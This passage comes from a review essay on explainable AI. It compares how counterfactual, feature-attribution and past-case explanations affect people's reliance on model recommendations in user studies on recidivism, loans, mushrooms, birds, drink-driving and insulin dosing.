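*Adjust for Trust* provides some evidence, although it tested a more direct challenge than a counterfactual. Its assistant gave reasons against its own recommendation. When it gave them only while users reported high trust, overreliance at those times fell by 10–23% and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 8–20%. The benefits were smaller when it gave the reasons every time. In one setting, users with high trust did worse than with no challenge, possibly because they had stopped evaluating the reasons closely.

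## Accuracy and calibration compared across explanation types

Lee and Chew's participants saw counterfactuals alongside an attribution, so the stroke experiment could not measure the effect of counterfactuals alone. In two larger experiments, some people saw counterfactuals, others saw attributions, and a control group saw only the model's output. Both experiments included a task of predicting whether defendants would commit another crime.

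Feature attributions did better in the first experiment. In the second, no explanation did better overall than the model's output alone, although one version of the counterfactual explanations seemed to help when the model was wrong.

### Four explanations on two tasks

Wang and Yin published the first experiment in 2021. In it, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 predicted whether the main trees in an area were spruce/fir or something else. Each person worked through 32 cases, including some with high model confidence and some with low. For each case, they made a prediction, saw the model's, and then gave a final answer.

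The control group saw only the model's prediction. Each of the other four groups also saw one type of explanation. For a loan application, the four types might look like this:

| Explanation | What the loan officer would see |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | Debts matter most to the model, followed by income and time in the job |
| Feature contribution | This applicant's debts pushed towards rejection, and the income pushed slightly towards approval |
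| Nearest neighbours | Similar past applicants, with whether each one repaid |
| Counterfactual | With debts of €5,000, the model would have recommended approval |

Feature contributions, the kind of attribution SHAP produces, show which way each input pushed the prediction, whereas feature importance shows only how much each input matters. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which studies loan decisions, displays contributions as a bar chart.

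Wang and Yin judged each explanation by whether it helped people understand the model, recognise when its predictions were uncertain, and calibrate their trust. They tested understanding with factual questions about the model and asked people how well they thought they understood it. They distinguished appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust, which correspond to appropriate reliance, overreliance and underreliance.

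For predicting reoffending, feature contribution met more of the three criteria than the other explanations did. According to *Guided By AI* (2024), a study of tools for exploring data, feature contribution made people more aware of the model's uncertainty and helped them calibrate their trust. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibration. For predicting tree cover, many of the explanations met none of the criteria.

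Wang and Yin chose counterfactuals partly because others considered them the type of explanation closest to how people explain their own decisions. That resemblance did not appear to help people decide when to trust the model, which weakens the case for favouring counterfactuals on those grounds.

An explanation can improve calibration and still increase overreliance. Chen and colleagues list Wang and Yin's experiment among several in which attributions made people more likely to follow a model when it was wrong. Suppose a model is right in 24 of 32 cases, and an attribution leads someone to accept two more of the right predictions and one more of the eight wrong ones. The person makes one more correct decision overall, but their overreliance rate rises by 12.5 percentage points.

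### Why knowledge of the subject may matter

In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forest cover. Chen and colleagues describe a theory that could explain why this difference matters. It distinguishes how a model uses features to make a prediction from how someone ought to use them. An attribution shows only how the model uses the features, so the person has to work out how they ought to be used.

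If a feature contribution shows that a defendant's young age raised the predicted risk, most people can ask whether this makes sense, because they have some idea of whether young people reoffend more often. Most people have no idea whether a particular elevation or soil type should make spruce more likely, so they can see how these features affected the prediction but have nothing to compare it with.

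Showing the direction of each effect probably helps too. Someone who knows about crime will find little to disagree with in a chart that shows only that age is important, but they have a specific reason for doubt if it shows that a long criminal record lowered the predicted risk.

The direction of each feature's contribution can also reveal uncertainty, because contributions that nearly cancel out suggest a close case. A counterfactual can do the same when a small change reverses the prediction, but people then have to judge whether the change is small. It is not obvious whether "one fewer prior conviction" is a smaller change than "four years older".

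This explanation fits the results, but the two tasks differ in other ways. Reoffending depends partly on events after the prediction, while the trees already exist when the prediction is made. People may also have stronger moral views about defendants than about forests. The pilot study measured how much people thought they knew, which may not match how well they could predict.

Wang and Yin's *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022) extends the earlier work with a third experiment and compares two types of model, one more complex than the other. Complexity could have been a serious problem for attributions, because when features interact, attributions can fail to show what would change the decision.

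Feature contribution still met more of the criteria when the model was complex, as long as people knew something about the task. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give examples in which an attribution can mislead someone about a particular decision. This result is compatible with those examples, but it suggests that such cases were not common or harmful enough to cancel out the benefit.

### Forecasting with SHAP or DiCE

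Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, compared SHAP with DiCE. They recruited 738 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, and kept the 559 who passed the attention checks and gave usable answers. Each participant rated, from 0 to 10, how likely each of 30 defendants was to commit another crime before trial.

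The defendants were real, so the researchers knew what had happened to them. Their records came from the news organisation ProPublica, which published them in 2016 as part of an investigation into COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used by many US courts. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their own model on these records, using each defendant's age, prior convictions, juvenile felony and misdemeanour charges, type of offence, and whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour.

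The model was only moderately good. Given one defendant who had reoffended and one who had not, it would score the first higher about 68% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as comparable to COMPAS and to the Public Safety Assessment, which the judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study used.

One group of participants forecast without the model, and a second also saw its score. The other four groups saw the score and one of these explanations:

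- Complete attribution listed the features that raised the defendant's risk and those that lowered it, starting with the most influential.
- Selective attribution showed only the most influential feature in each direction.
- Diverse counterfactuals gave three altered profiles that would have moved the defendant across the line between low or medium risk (0 to 5) and high risk (above 5). Any of the six features could change.
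- Selective counterfactuals also gave three altered profiles, but only age, prior convictions and the level of the charge could change.

All participants also saw the defendant's race and gender, which the model did not use, because judges would have that information.

### How much of the model's advantage people gained

Ibrahim and colleagues converted each forecast to a probability, so that 7 out of 10 became 70%, and calculated its Brier score. They subtracted this from 1 to get a prediction score in which higher numbers are better. They then calculated each group's gain:

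gain = (group's score − unaided group's score) / (model's score − unaided group's score)

A gain of 0 means a group did no better than people without the model, and a gain of 1 means it did as well as the model. The model scored 0.80, and the results imply that the unaided group scored about 0.71. The group that saw the model's output without an explanation scored 0.76, so it gained a little over half of the model's 0.09 advantage over the unaided group.

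| What people saw with the profile | Prediction score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained model score | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Complete attribution | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Selective attribution | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |

All four explanation groups did significantly better than the unaided group, but none did significantly better than the group with the unexplained score. Both attribution groups had higher gains than both counterfactual groups, but the differences are small. The gains in the top and bottom rows differ by less than 0.02 on the prediction score.

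Someone who answered 5 out of 10 for every defendant would have scored 0.75. The unaided group did worse than that, and the groups with the model did about as well. The model itself scored only 0.05 better than this baseline. People may feel they know something about reoffending, as Wang and Yin's pilot participants did, without being able to predict it.

This also limits what the experiment can show about explanations. Even a careful person who understood every explanation perfectly would have had little information to help them improve on the model. The sceptics predict that explanations make little difference, and they are most likely to be right about this kind of task, where nobody can check the answer and the outcome is hard to predict from the record.

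The results are also evidence against keeping explanations short. Both selective explanations had lower gains than their fuller versions, although Miller argued that people prefer explanations that select a few causes. Participants also rated selective counterfactuals as the least useful, at an average of 2.85 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for the other explanations.

Poor feature selection may be the reason. Ibrahim and colleagues chose the three features for the selective counterfactuals because they thought these carried more weight in the Public Safety Assessment's formula. A different feature may have mattered more to their own model, or to a particular defendant. Some participants objected to how often the selective counterfactuals changed age, although participants regularly named age as an important factor.

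### When the model was wrong

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that, for defendants whom the model had put on the wrong side of the high-risk threshold, people who saw diverse counterfactuals made significantly better forecasts than people who saw the score without an explanation. None of the other explanations had this effect.

Supporters of counterfactuals would predict this result, and it agrees with the stroke experiment. One participant's comment shows how it could happen. The person thought the algorithm was "off base" because it would have given a defendant a lower score for having more juvenile misdemeanour charges. The counterfactual had revealed this pattern, and the participant knew enough to question it.

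But people can also do better on a model's mistakes without recognising any of them. Suppose the model gives ten defendants a score of 8, and eight of them reoffend, as they should if the score is well calibrated. One person repeats the model's 8 each time. Another is unsure about the model and answers 6 each time. Their squared errors would add up as follows:

| | Forecast of 8 | Forecast of 6 |
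|---|---|---|
| Eight defendants who reoffend | 0.32 | 1.28 |
| Two defendants who do not | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Total error | 1.60 | 2.00 |

The second person does much better on the two defendants the model got wrong, but worse overall. They moved every forecast towards the middle of the scale without identifying those two defendants. Moving a forecast this way helps when the model is wrong and hurts when it is right. Explanation B in the earlier example of 100 cases had a similar effect, because it made people more sceptical of the model but no better at telling when it was wrong.

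Counterfactuals might encourage this because they show what it would take to cross the threshold of 5. One participant described doing something similar when a defendant was near the age at which the AI's risk score would have been lower: "I usually did lower the prediction number to correspond." That could be sensible if the model's score jumps sharply at a certain age. But if the model has already properly accounted for the defendant's age, the participant is counting it twice.

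The overall gains are consistent with this explanation, since the group shown diverse counterfactuals did slightly worse than the group shown the unexplained score, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The best test would be to compare the groups on the defendants the model got right. If people shown diverse counterfactuals did worse on these defendants, they were probably just less willing to follow the model. Ibrahim and colleagues report this comparison only for the model's errors.

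Race may also have affected how people adjusted the model's scores. On average, participants lowered the scores more for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference was largest with diverse counterfactuals (0.59) and smallest when the score had no explanation (0.15). One participant said they expected the algorithm to be racist, so they reduced its scores for Black defendants. Someone who does this may correct some of the model's false alarms, but the explanation has not helped them find those errors.

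### Judging the model's accuracy and fairness

After making their forecasts, participants rated how accurate and fair the model was. The model was more accurate for some participants than for others, because they did not all see the same defendants. Ibrahim and colleagues could therefore check whether people who had seen a more accurate model also gave it higher ratings.

This happened only in the group with diverse counterfactuals. The researchers measured fairness by comparing how often the model wrongly labelled Black and white defendants as high risk. Only people shown the complete attribution gave higher fairness ratings when the difference between these rates was smaller.

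It is hard to see how the attribution could have had this effect, because the model did not use race and so race could not appear in the lists of features. To notice a difference in false alarms, participants would have had to work out which defendants the model had misjudged and then compare them by race. Another participant reported pairs of defendants who differed only in race but received quite different scores. The model could not have scored such a pair differently, so the participant must have missed some other difference.

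Ibrahim and colleagues also measured how far the model influenced each forecast:

influence = (person's forecast − average unaided forecast) / (model's forecast − average unaided forecast)

This is similar to the weight of advice, except that it uses other people's unaided forecasts in place of the person's own first estimate.

In all five groups that saw the model's score, including the group given no explanation, the model had more influence on people for whom it was more accurate. So people did not need an explanation to make this adjustment. The model did not have less influence in any group when it was less fair.

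In every group, the average participant was between "moderately" and "very" confident in their forecasts, but more confident participants were not more accurate. Participants who found an explanation more useful did not make better forecasts either.

The result for influence is surprising because in four of the five groups, people's forecasts tracked the model's accuracy but their accuracy ratings did not. Perhaps people responded to something they could not put into words in a survey. The particular defendants they saw may also explain the result. A set with many clear-cut cases would make the model more accurate and its scores more believable, so people would follow it more closely without having judged its accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues do not describe telling participants what the defendants went on to do, and without that feedback it would have been difficult to learn how often the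 model was right.

### How many comparisons the researchers ran

Ibrahim and colleagues tested five aspects of reliability in each of the five groups that saw the model, which makes 25 tests:

| | Confidence matched own performance | Rated accuracy correctly | Adjusted to accuracy | Rated fairness correctly | Adjusted to fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained score | No | No | Yes | No | No |
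| Diverse counterfactuals | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Selective counterfactuals | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Complete attribution | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Selective attribution | No | No | Yes | No | No |

"Yes" means that the relationship was in the desired direction and statistically significant, and "no" means that it was not significant.

The column for adjusting to accuracy is the most convincing, because all five groups showed the effect, each with a p-value below 0.008. Only two of the 20 tests in the other four columns were significant at the 0.05 level. If there were no real effects, we would still expect about one significant result. We would get two or more about a quarter of the time, assuming the tests are independent, though some would be in the wrong direction.

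Only the two isolated results distinguish counterfactuals from attributions, and Ibrahim and colleagues report no correction for multiple comparisons. The finding about the model's errors has the same weakness, because it comes from comparing four explanations with the score shown without an explanation, and only one of the four comparisons was significant at the 0.05 level.

A second problem is that all of these tests are run within one group or against the unexplained score. Diverse counterfactuals passed the test on the model's errors and complete attribution did not, but the two results could be just on either side of the cut-off. Showing that diverse counterfactuals were better would require a direct test between the two groups, which the paper does not include.

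These findings are therefore good reasons to run another experiment, but weak evidence for choosing a design. The evidence that explanations had no overall benefit is stronger, because all four led to smaller gains than the score alone.

### Why the two experiments disagree about calibration

Wang and Yin counted how often people followed right and wrong predictions, and found that attributions helped people calibrate their trust. Ibrahim and colleagues instead checked whether people who saw a more accurate model followed it more, and found that they did, with or without an explanation.

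If the model is right 60% of the time for one participant and 80% of the time for another, and the second follows it more often, the two are well calibrated in Ibrahim and colleagues' sense. But they may be unable to tell which predictions are wrong, and would then look poorly calibrated in Wang and Yin's experiment. In Guo and colleagues' terms, they may have little reliance loss but a lot of discrimination loss.

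The procedures also differed. Wang and Yin's participants made their own prediction before seeing the model's, which may have prompted them to compare the explanation with their own reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues showed participants the profile, the score and the explanation together. An attribution may be more useful to someone who has already thought about the case.

The counterfactuals in the second experiment were also not especially good examples of the method. DiCE generated them at random, and participants complained that some described a very different person, with "really high numbers of other convictions" or an extreme difference in age. Another participant ignored them because they did not explain the algorithm's actual decision. Participants had fewer complaints about the attributions, mostly about whether a feature belonged on the high-risk or low-risk list.

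### Explaining with past cases

Several experiments have compared attributions with a third option, showing people similar cases from the model's training data. A counterfactual also describes a similar case, but an invented one. A past case really happened, so the system may be able to show how it turned out.

In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2022) asked 501 people to decide about wild mushrooms with the help of an image classifier. Some saw attribution maps that highlighted parts of the photograph, some saw photographs of similar mushrooms, and others saw visual concepts the classifier had detected. The photographs of similar mushrooms improved decisions the most. The attribution maps were less useful than the researchers had expected.

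The benefits varied between mushrooms and were greatest when an explanation happened to reveal a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one. For example, someone who sees that a mushroom looks nothing like the supposedly similar ones has a good reason to leave it alone. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify an answer.

Chen and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at how people use both kinds of explanation. They asked 26 people to think aloud while either judging from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or working out someone's profession from an online biography. Participants first judged 16 cases alone and later judged the same cases with an AI, which was right in ten of them. They saw attributions from LIME for half of the cases, and two similar past cases with the AI's predictions and the true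 answers for the other half.

People shown feature attributions were no more accurate than they had been alone, and they followed too many of the AI's mistakes. They relied less on wrong predictions when shown past cases instead, and did better than either they or the AI could do alone.

The recordings suggest several reasons. In the biography task, the attributions appeared as coloured highlights on the text. One participant described scanning the highlighted words instead of reading more of the biography, and another said the highlights made them "think less". Past cases appeared separately, so people could form an opinion before looking at them, or ignore them if they were already sure.

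People overrode the AI for three main reasons. Some had a strong opinion about the answer. One participant, for example, ignored the AI because they knew that truck drivers can earn a lot. Some disagreed with how the AI had used a feature. Others judged a prediction unreliable based on what they knew about AI's limits. Past cases were especially helpful for judging reliability, because people could see when the AI had been wrong about someone similar.

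Feature attributions sometimes persuaded people to switch to a wrong answer. When the AI predicted "professor" and highlighted medical words, one participant reasoned that the person could be a medical professor and accepted the prediction. The participant made the evidence fit the AI's answer, a problem Fok and Weld warned about.

The past cases also gave people more information. Someone who copied the true answers from the most similar past cases would have been right 63% of the time on income and 60% on biographies. The cases therefore worked partly as a second opinion. Unlike an attribution, they could have helped even the perfectly rational decision-maker in Guo and colleagues' framework.

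The study was also small, and most participants had graduate degrees and experience with machine learning. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention than usual. No group saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the study cannot show whether attributions were worse than no explanation.

### Past cases without their outcomes

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) helps separate the effect of seeing examples from the effect of knowing the answers. In the study, 274 people identified birds in 12 photographs, with reference pictures of each species. After giving a first answer, they saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. The AI was right for seven of the 12 photographs.

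One group saw only the suggestion. A second saw a SHAP map of the photograph, a third saw two similar photographs from the training data, and a fourth saw the similar photographs with SHAP maps on them. The researchers left out the species names from the similar photographs because attributions do not contain that information.

| | Suggestion only | SHAP | Similar photographs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
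| Final accuracy | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| Relative AI reliance | 41.1% | 33.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| Relative self-reliance | 88.8% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 72.7% |

Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that any explanation improved reliance. The two groups that saw similar photographs were more likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. People without an explanation already did better than the AI's 58%, so they did not need one to benefit somewhat from working with it.

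The missing labels may explain the difference. Two photographs of similar-looking birds seem to support the AI's suggestion, but without the names, people cannot tell whether the birds belong to the suggested species. In Chen and colleagues' study, the examples included the true answers, which could contradict the AI. The experiments also used different tasks and different kinds of participants, so only an experiment that showed the same examples with and without labels could determine whether the labels caused the difference.

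Labels do not guarantee appropriate reliance, however. Chen and colleagues report that past cases supported it less well than attributions did in Wang and Yin's experiment, where the researchers had looked for examples with different true outcomes. A loan officer who sees one similar applicant who repaid and another who defaulted may not know which to learn from.

Casolin and colleagues also describe a clinical experiment by Du and colleagues in which attributions and examples did not significantly change how often people accepted recommendations. Past cases seem most useful when people can compare them closely with the current case and find out whether the AI was right about them, but the evidence overall does not show that they are always better than attributions.

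A bank would have trouble meeting the second condition. It knows whether past applicants repaid only if it lent them money. If the model recommends rejection, the most similar applicants with known outcomes will be people who got a loan despite a similar record. A previous officer may have approved them because of something missing from the data, such as a guarantee from a relative. Their repayment could therefore make the current applicant's risk look lower than it is.

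## Whether understanding the model leads to better reliance

Past cases can help people because they add information to the recommendation. Attributions and counterfactuals describe only the model, so the argument for them depends on both whether they help people understand the model and whether that understanding makes people better at knowing when to follow it.

Researchers have tested whether explanations improve people's understanding of a model more often than whether that understanding improves reliance. They usually measure understanding by simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's output for a new case.

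### Predicting the output and judging the recommendation

A loan officer can already see the model's recommendation, so being able to predict it is useful only if it helps the officer notice where the model goes wrong. Noticing these errors also takes some knowledge of lending.

The three-input loan model shows the difference. Its score is 0.05 × income − 0.60 × missed payments − 0.03 × debt, with income and debt in thousands of dollars, and it recommends approval at 1.0 or above. Suppose the weight on missed payments is twice what it should be, and the correct weight is 0.30. For an applicant who earns $44,000, has missed two payments and owes $20,000, the scores are:

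model's score = 2.2 − 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.4

correct score = 2.2 − 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.0

The model wrongly recommends rejection. One officer has learned the model's weights exactly and could have predicted the 0.4, but assumes the weights are sensible and follows the recommendation. A second officer has only a rough idea of the weights, but has noticed that the model penalizes missed payments heavily, knows from experience that many borrowers who miss payments catch up, and overrules the recommendation. The second officer makes the better decision, even though the first would do better on a test of simulatability.

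### Learning to predict a drink-driving app

Supporters of counterfactuals have some evidence for the first link. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict the decisions of SafeLimit, a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula to five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full or empty.

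Participants first judged 40 drinkers and saw the app's decision after each answer. One group also read a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4. A second group read a causal explanation, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new drinkers without feedback or explanations.

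Over both stages, the counterfactual group predicted the app's answers correctly 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, and it amounts to about two more correct predictions in every 40. Someone who always answered "over" would have got 20 of the 40 right.

The counterfactuals may have helped simply by giving people more data. A person who reads that John would have been under the limit with 3 units learns the app's decision in two cases, John's actual one and a hypothetical one. The causal explanation identifies the same input but doesn't give a second case. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may have rated the causal explanations poorly because they lack this information.

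People trusted the app more and were more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, although the two groups were about equally good at predicting the app. But neither rating was significantly higher with counterfactuals than in the control group, which got no explanation. Average trust scores were 26.2 with counterfactuals, 23.1 with no explanation and 20.2 with causal explanations, so part of the gap between the two kinds of explanation comes from people disliking the causal ones.

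The type of input made a bigger difference than the type of explanation. Participants predicted the app's output more accurately when the input was a category, such as gender, than when it was a quantity, such as weight. They also improved with practice on the categories but not on the quantities. This may be because the quantities had more values to keep track of. In the experiment, gender had two values, weight had 36 and drinking time had 60. Most of the inputs a loan officer sees, such as income and debt, are quantities.

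Performance improved with practice by a similar amount in all three groups, including the one that saw no explanations. The improvement therefore does not show that counterfactuals about categories teach people more, or that counterfactuals should change categories whenever they can.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, gave an adapted version of this task to 14 AI models as stand-ins for people, and eight of them put the three conditions in the same order as the human results. Such tests may help researchers choose which explanations to test with people, but this one did not measure how people rely on recommendations. A separate test of reliance in the same paper did not include counterfactuals.

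### When the app is always wrong

SafeLimit followed the correct formula, so predicting the app's decisions and judging the truth were the same task. *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI* (Celar, 2023), a doctoral thesis that Byrne supervised, separated these tasks in four experiments with 731 people in total. Participants studied a series of decisions with counterfactual or causal explanations. In two experiments they then predicted the app's decisions on new cases, and in the other two they made their own decisions, such as whether they would be prepared to drive. In one experiment of each kind, the app's decisions and the explanations were all wrong.

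Some participants used a chemical-safety app instead of the drink-driving one. The cases had the same values and logic, but with unfamiliar names, so that units of alcohol became pH, for example. Any difference between the two apps should therefore come from what people already knew. The table shows how often their answers matched the app's decisions:

| | Drink-driving | Chemical safety |
|---|---|---|
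| App right, people predict its decisions | 66% | 56% |
| App right, people make their own decisions | 63% | 57% |
| App wrong, people predict its decisions | 42% | 52% |
| App wrong, people make their own decisions | 43% | 53% |

When the drink-driving app was wrong, any answer that matched the app's was also wrong, so someone with perfect simulatability would have got all of these cases wrong. People who matched the app 42% of the time agreed with the correct formula the other 58%. They predicted the app poorly because they relied on what they knew about alcohol, which kept them closer to the truth.

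The wrong examples may still have misled some people, since agreement with the correct formula was 66% when the app was right and 58% when it was wrong. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments. With the chemical app, people had no prior knowledge to use, and their answers were close to chance.

When the app was right, people found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but predicted its decisions equally well with either. When people made their own decisions, those who had read counterfactuals matched a correct app more often than those who had read causal explanations, but did not match a wrong app more often. This second result favors counterfactuals more, because appropriate reliance means making better use of good advice without accepting more bad advice.

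The evidence for this is weak, though. Counterfactuals did clearly better on eight of the 16 cases and causal explanations on six. Counterfactuals helped more when the drinker was under the limit, and causal explanations when the drinker was over it. The better explanation in both situations was the one that mentioned being over the limit, so mentioning danger may have mattered more than the counterfactual form.

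Participants also made these decisions from memory, without a recommendation for the case in front of them. The experiment therefore tested what they had learned from the app's earlier decisions, but not whether they would have overruled a wrong recommendation on the screen.

### Following wrong insulin advice

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested both links, using a system that advised people with type 1 diabetes on their insulin dose. The participants were healthy people who imagined having the condition, because patients would have brought their own experience and habits to the task.

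Some participants saw a rule, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose if it had been above 30 degrees. This is very close to an interval counterfactual. Others saw two past situations, a similar one in which the same advice had proved correct and a contrasting one in which different advice had proved correct. A control group saw only the advice.

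Because the rules showed where the system's advice would change, Van der Waa and colleagues expected them to help people understand the system better, recognise when it was wrong and so make better decisions. They expected the examples to be more persuasive than the rules but to improve understanding less.

The rules improved understanding slightly, but neither type of explanation led to better decisions than the advice alone. Both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was incorrect. The rules were not expected to be persuasive, since they contain no evidence that the advice is right.

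According to Warren and colleagues' summary of the results, rules helped people identify the input that had determined the advice and made them feel that they understood the system better, but neither rules nor examples helped them predict what the system would do next. *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, the later comparison of single values with ranges, also found no improvement in how well people predicted the model.

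Van der Waa and colleagues think the explanations fell short because each covered only one decision and left out the reasons behind the advice. Someone who learns that temperature decided the dose still doesn't know why heat should affect insulin, or whether 30 degrees is a sensible threshold. Without that knowledge, the participants were like the officer who knows the loan model's weights but can't tell that one is too high.

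This does not necessarily contradict the stroke experiment, in which people agreed with fewer wrong outputs when they saw counterfactuals. Lee and Chew gave an explanation in every condition, so the two experiments made different comparisons.

### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

People can also draw false conclusions from an accurate explanation. If a chart shows that debts matter most to a loan model overall, an officer could conclude that debts were the main reason for rejecting this applicant, or that paying them off would help, but the chart supports neither conclusion. If a counterfactual mentions only debts, the officer might mistakenly assume that they were the most important input.

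In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They showed 200 people explanations of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. Each person saw a chart of feature importance, a counterfactual, a map of how the prediction changed with two of the inputs, and the model itself, which was either a short equation or a decision tree.

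For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second, so the correct answer to the second was always "impossible to infer". For the importance chart, for example, one of these second statements was that a higher body mass index and insulin level would raise the predicted risk. The chart showed how much these inputs mattered, but not whether raising them would increase or decrease the predicted risk.

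Participants judged the first kind of statement correctly 68% of the time with the importance chart and 53% with the counterfactual. But for the second kind, they recognised 39% of the time with the counterfactual that they could not infer the answer, significantly more often than with any of the other explanations. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest to understand are also the easiest to over-interpret.

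This is a modest advantage for counterfactuals. Three in five people still drew a conclusion that the counterfactual did not support, and someone guessing at random among the three answers would have been right a third of the time. Confusion could also explain some of the difference, since participants rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the importance chart. A person who does not understand an explanation may choose "cannot infer" for both statements, which lowers the score on the first and raises it on the second.

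The chart also ranked inputs for the model as a whole, unlike the attributions in most of the experiments on reliance. The mistake about direction would be harder to make with SHAP, but people can misread SHAP too. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw attributions for single cases drew conclusions about the whole model.

With the importance chart, people who drew the unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw it. A loan officer with the wrong idea of the model could therefore be harder to correct than one who is unsure. With counterfactuals, the two groups did not differ significantly in confidence.

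The format may have influenced the results, because the importance scores appeared as a bar chart and the counterfactuals as sentences. *Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (Delaunay, 2024) covers how people perceive explanations, and a 2025 experiment by Delaunay and colleagues compared attributions, rules and counterfactuals, each presented as text and as graphics. The type of explanation mainly affected comprehension, while the graphical format affected confidence. Comparing a chart of SHAP scores with a written counterfactual could easily confuse the effect of explanation type with the effect of format.

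### Feeling that one understands

Many studies ask people whether they understand a system instead of testing their understanding. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) did this in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, but they also recorded what people decided. The 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about short stories, such as what a character would probably prefer, and a virtual robot suggested answers. In the main part of the experiment, the robot was wrong on five of the 14 questions.

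One group saw only the suggestions, and seven groups also saw an explanation. The counterfactual explanation described how the story would have to change for the robot to suggest its second choice. The feature importance explanation gave each detail of the story a score. The other five groups saw similar cases, a decision tree, a sentence naming the most relevant detail, the probability of each answer, or the share of experts who had chosen each answer.

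Participants answered a 30-item questionnaire about how well they understood the robot's reasoning and whether they could apply it themselves. The average score was 177 with counterfactuals, 167 with feature importance and 158 with no explanation. Only counterfactuals scored significantly higher than no explanation, but the difference between counterfactuals and feature importance was not significant.

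Even so, the groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the robot, how often they accepted its right or wrong suggestions, or how many questions they answered correctly.

Individual participants who gave the explanations higher scores also trusted the robot more (ρ = 0.56), but they were only slightly more accurate (ρ = 0.15). Even that weak link may exist because doing well led people to rate the explanations more highly, since participants saw the right answer and their running total after each question.

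The experiment was a hard, perhaps unfair, test of the second link. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so there was no real model to understand. They also told participants that a different robot would answer each question, so learning one robot's habits would not have helped with the next. With around 36 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a small improvement. It therefore supports the claim that a high rating doesn't guarantee better decisions more strongly than the claim that understanding never helps.

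One participant in the loan study *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* said that an explanation "made it easy for making a decision but not sure about their reliability". Making decisions easier helps someone with many files to get through, but it can be dangerous if people save effort by not checking the AI's recommendations.

Which explanation people prefer also depends on the situation. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, asked 17 people to compare counterfactual and causal explanations from a smart-home system. If a lamp comes on unexpectedly, a causal explanation identifies the rule that switched it on, and a counterfactual describes what would have kept it off. People preferred causal explanations when time was short, and also because their language was simpler. They preferred counterfactuals when they wanted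 to fix a problem.

In the drink-driving experiment, by contrast, people preferred counterfactuals even when they had no problem to fix, and they predicted the app's output about as well with either kind of explanation. If a bank chose between the two by asking its staff, an officer with a long queue might answer differently from one advising an applicant on how to reapply. The bank still couldn't learn from their answers which kind of explanation leads to fewer bad loans.

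### Which link has support

The first link has some support. People predicted the drink-driving app's output slightly better with counterfactuals than with no explanation, and rules helped people identify the input behind a piece of insulin advice. There is little evidence that counterfactuals do this better than other explanations. Warren and colleagues found no significant advantage over causal explanations, which were sentences naming one input rather than sets of SHAP scores. There are also few user studies for such a popular method. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which only 21% included any test with users.

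The second link, from understanding to better reliance, has much less support. The insulin experiment comes closest to testing the whole chain, and in it explanations slightly improved people's understanding of the model but not their decisions. This does not rule out the link. If an explanation helps people predict the model correctly in two more cases out of 40, and only some of that knowledge helps them spot errors, the effect on decisions may be too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

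Wang and Yin's results for feature contribution are more favourable, but an explanation can improve both understanding and trust calibration without one causing the other. Someone might learn from an attribution how the model weighs age and, separately, notice an odd-looking score in the current case.

Researchers could test the link between understanding and reliance more directly by comparing each person's simulatability score with their relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. They would need to account for what each person knows about the subject, since the drink-driving results suggest that such knowledge can protect people from a bad model's mistakes even when they are poor at predicting its output.

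Researchers could also ask people to predict the model's mistakes instead of its outputs. A loan officer who knows that the model penalizes missed payments too heavily can use that knowledge when assessing the next applicant, even without being able to predict whether the applicant's score will be 0.4 or 0.6.

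## How much the explanation matters beside the task, the advice and its timing

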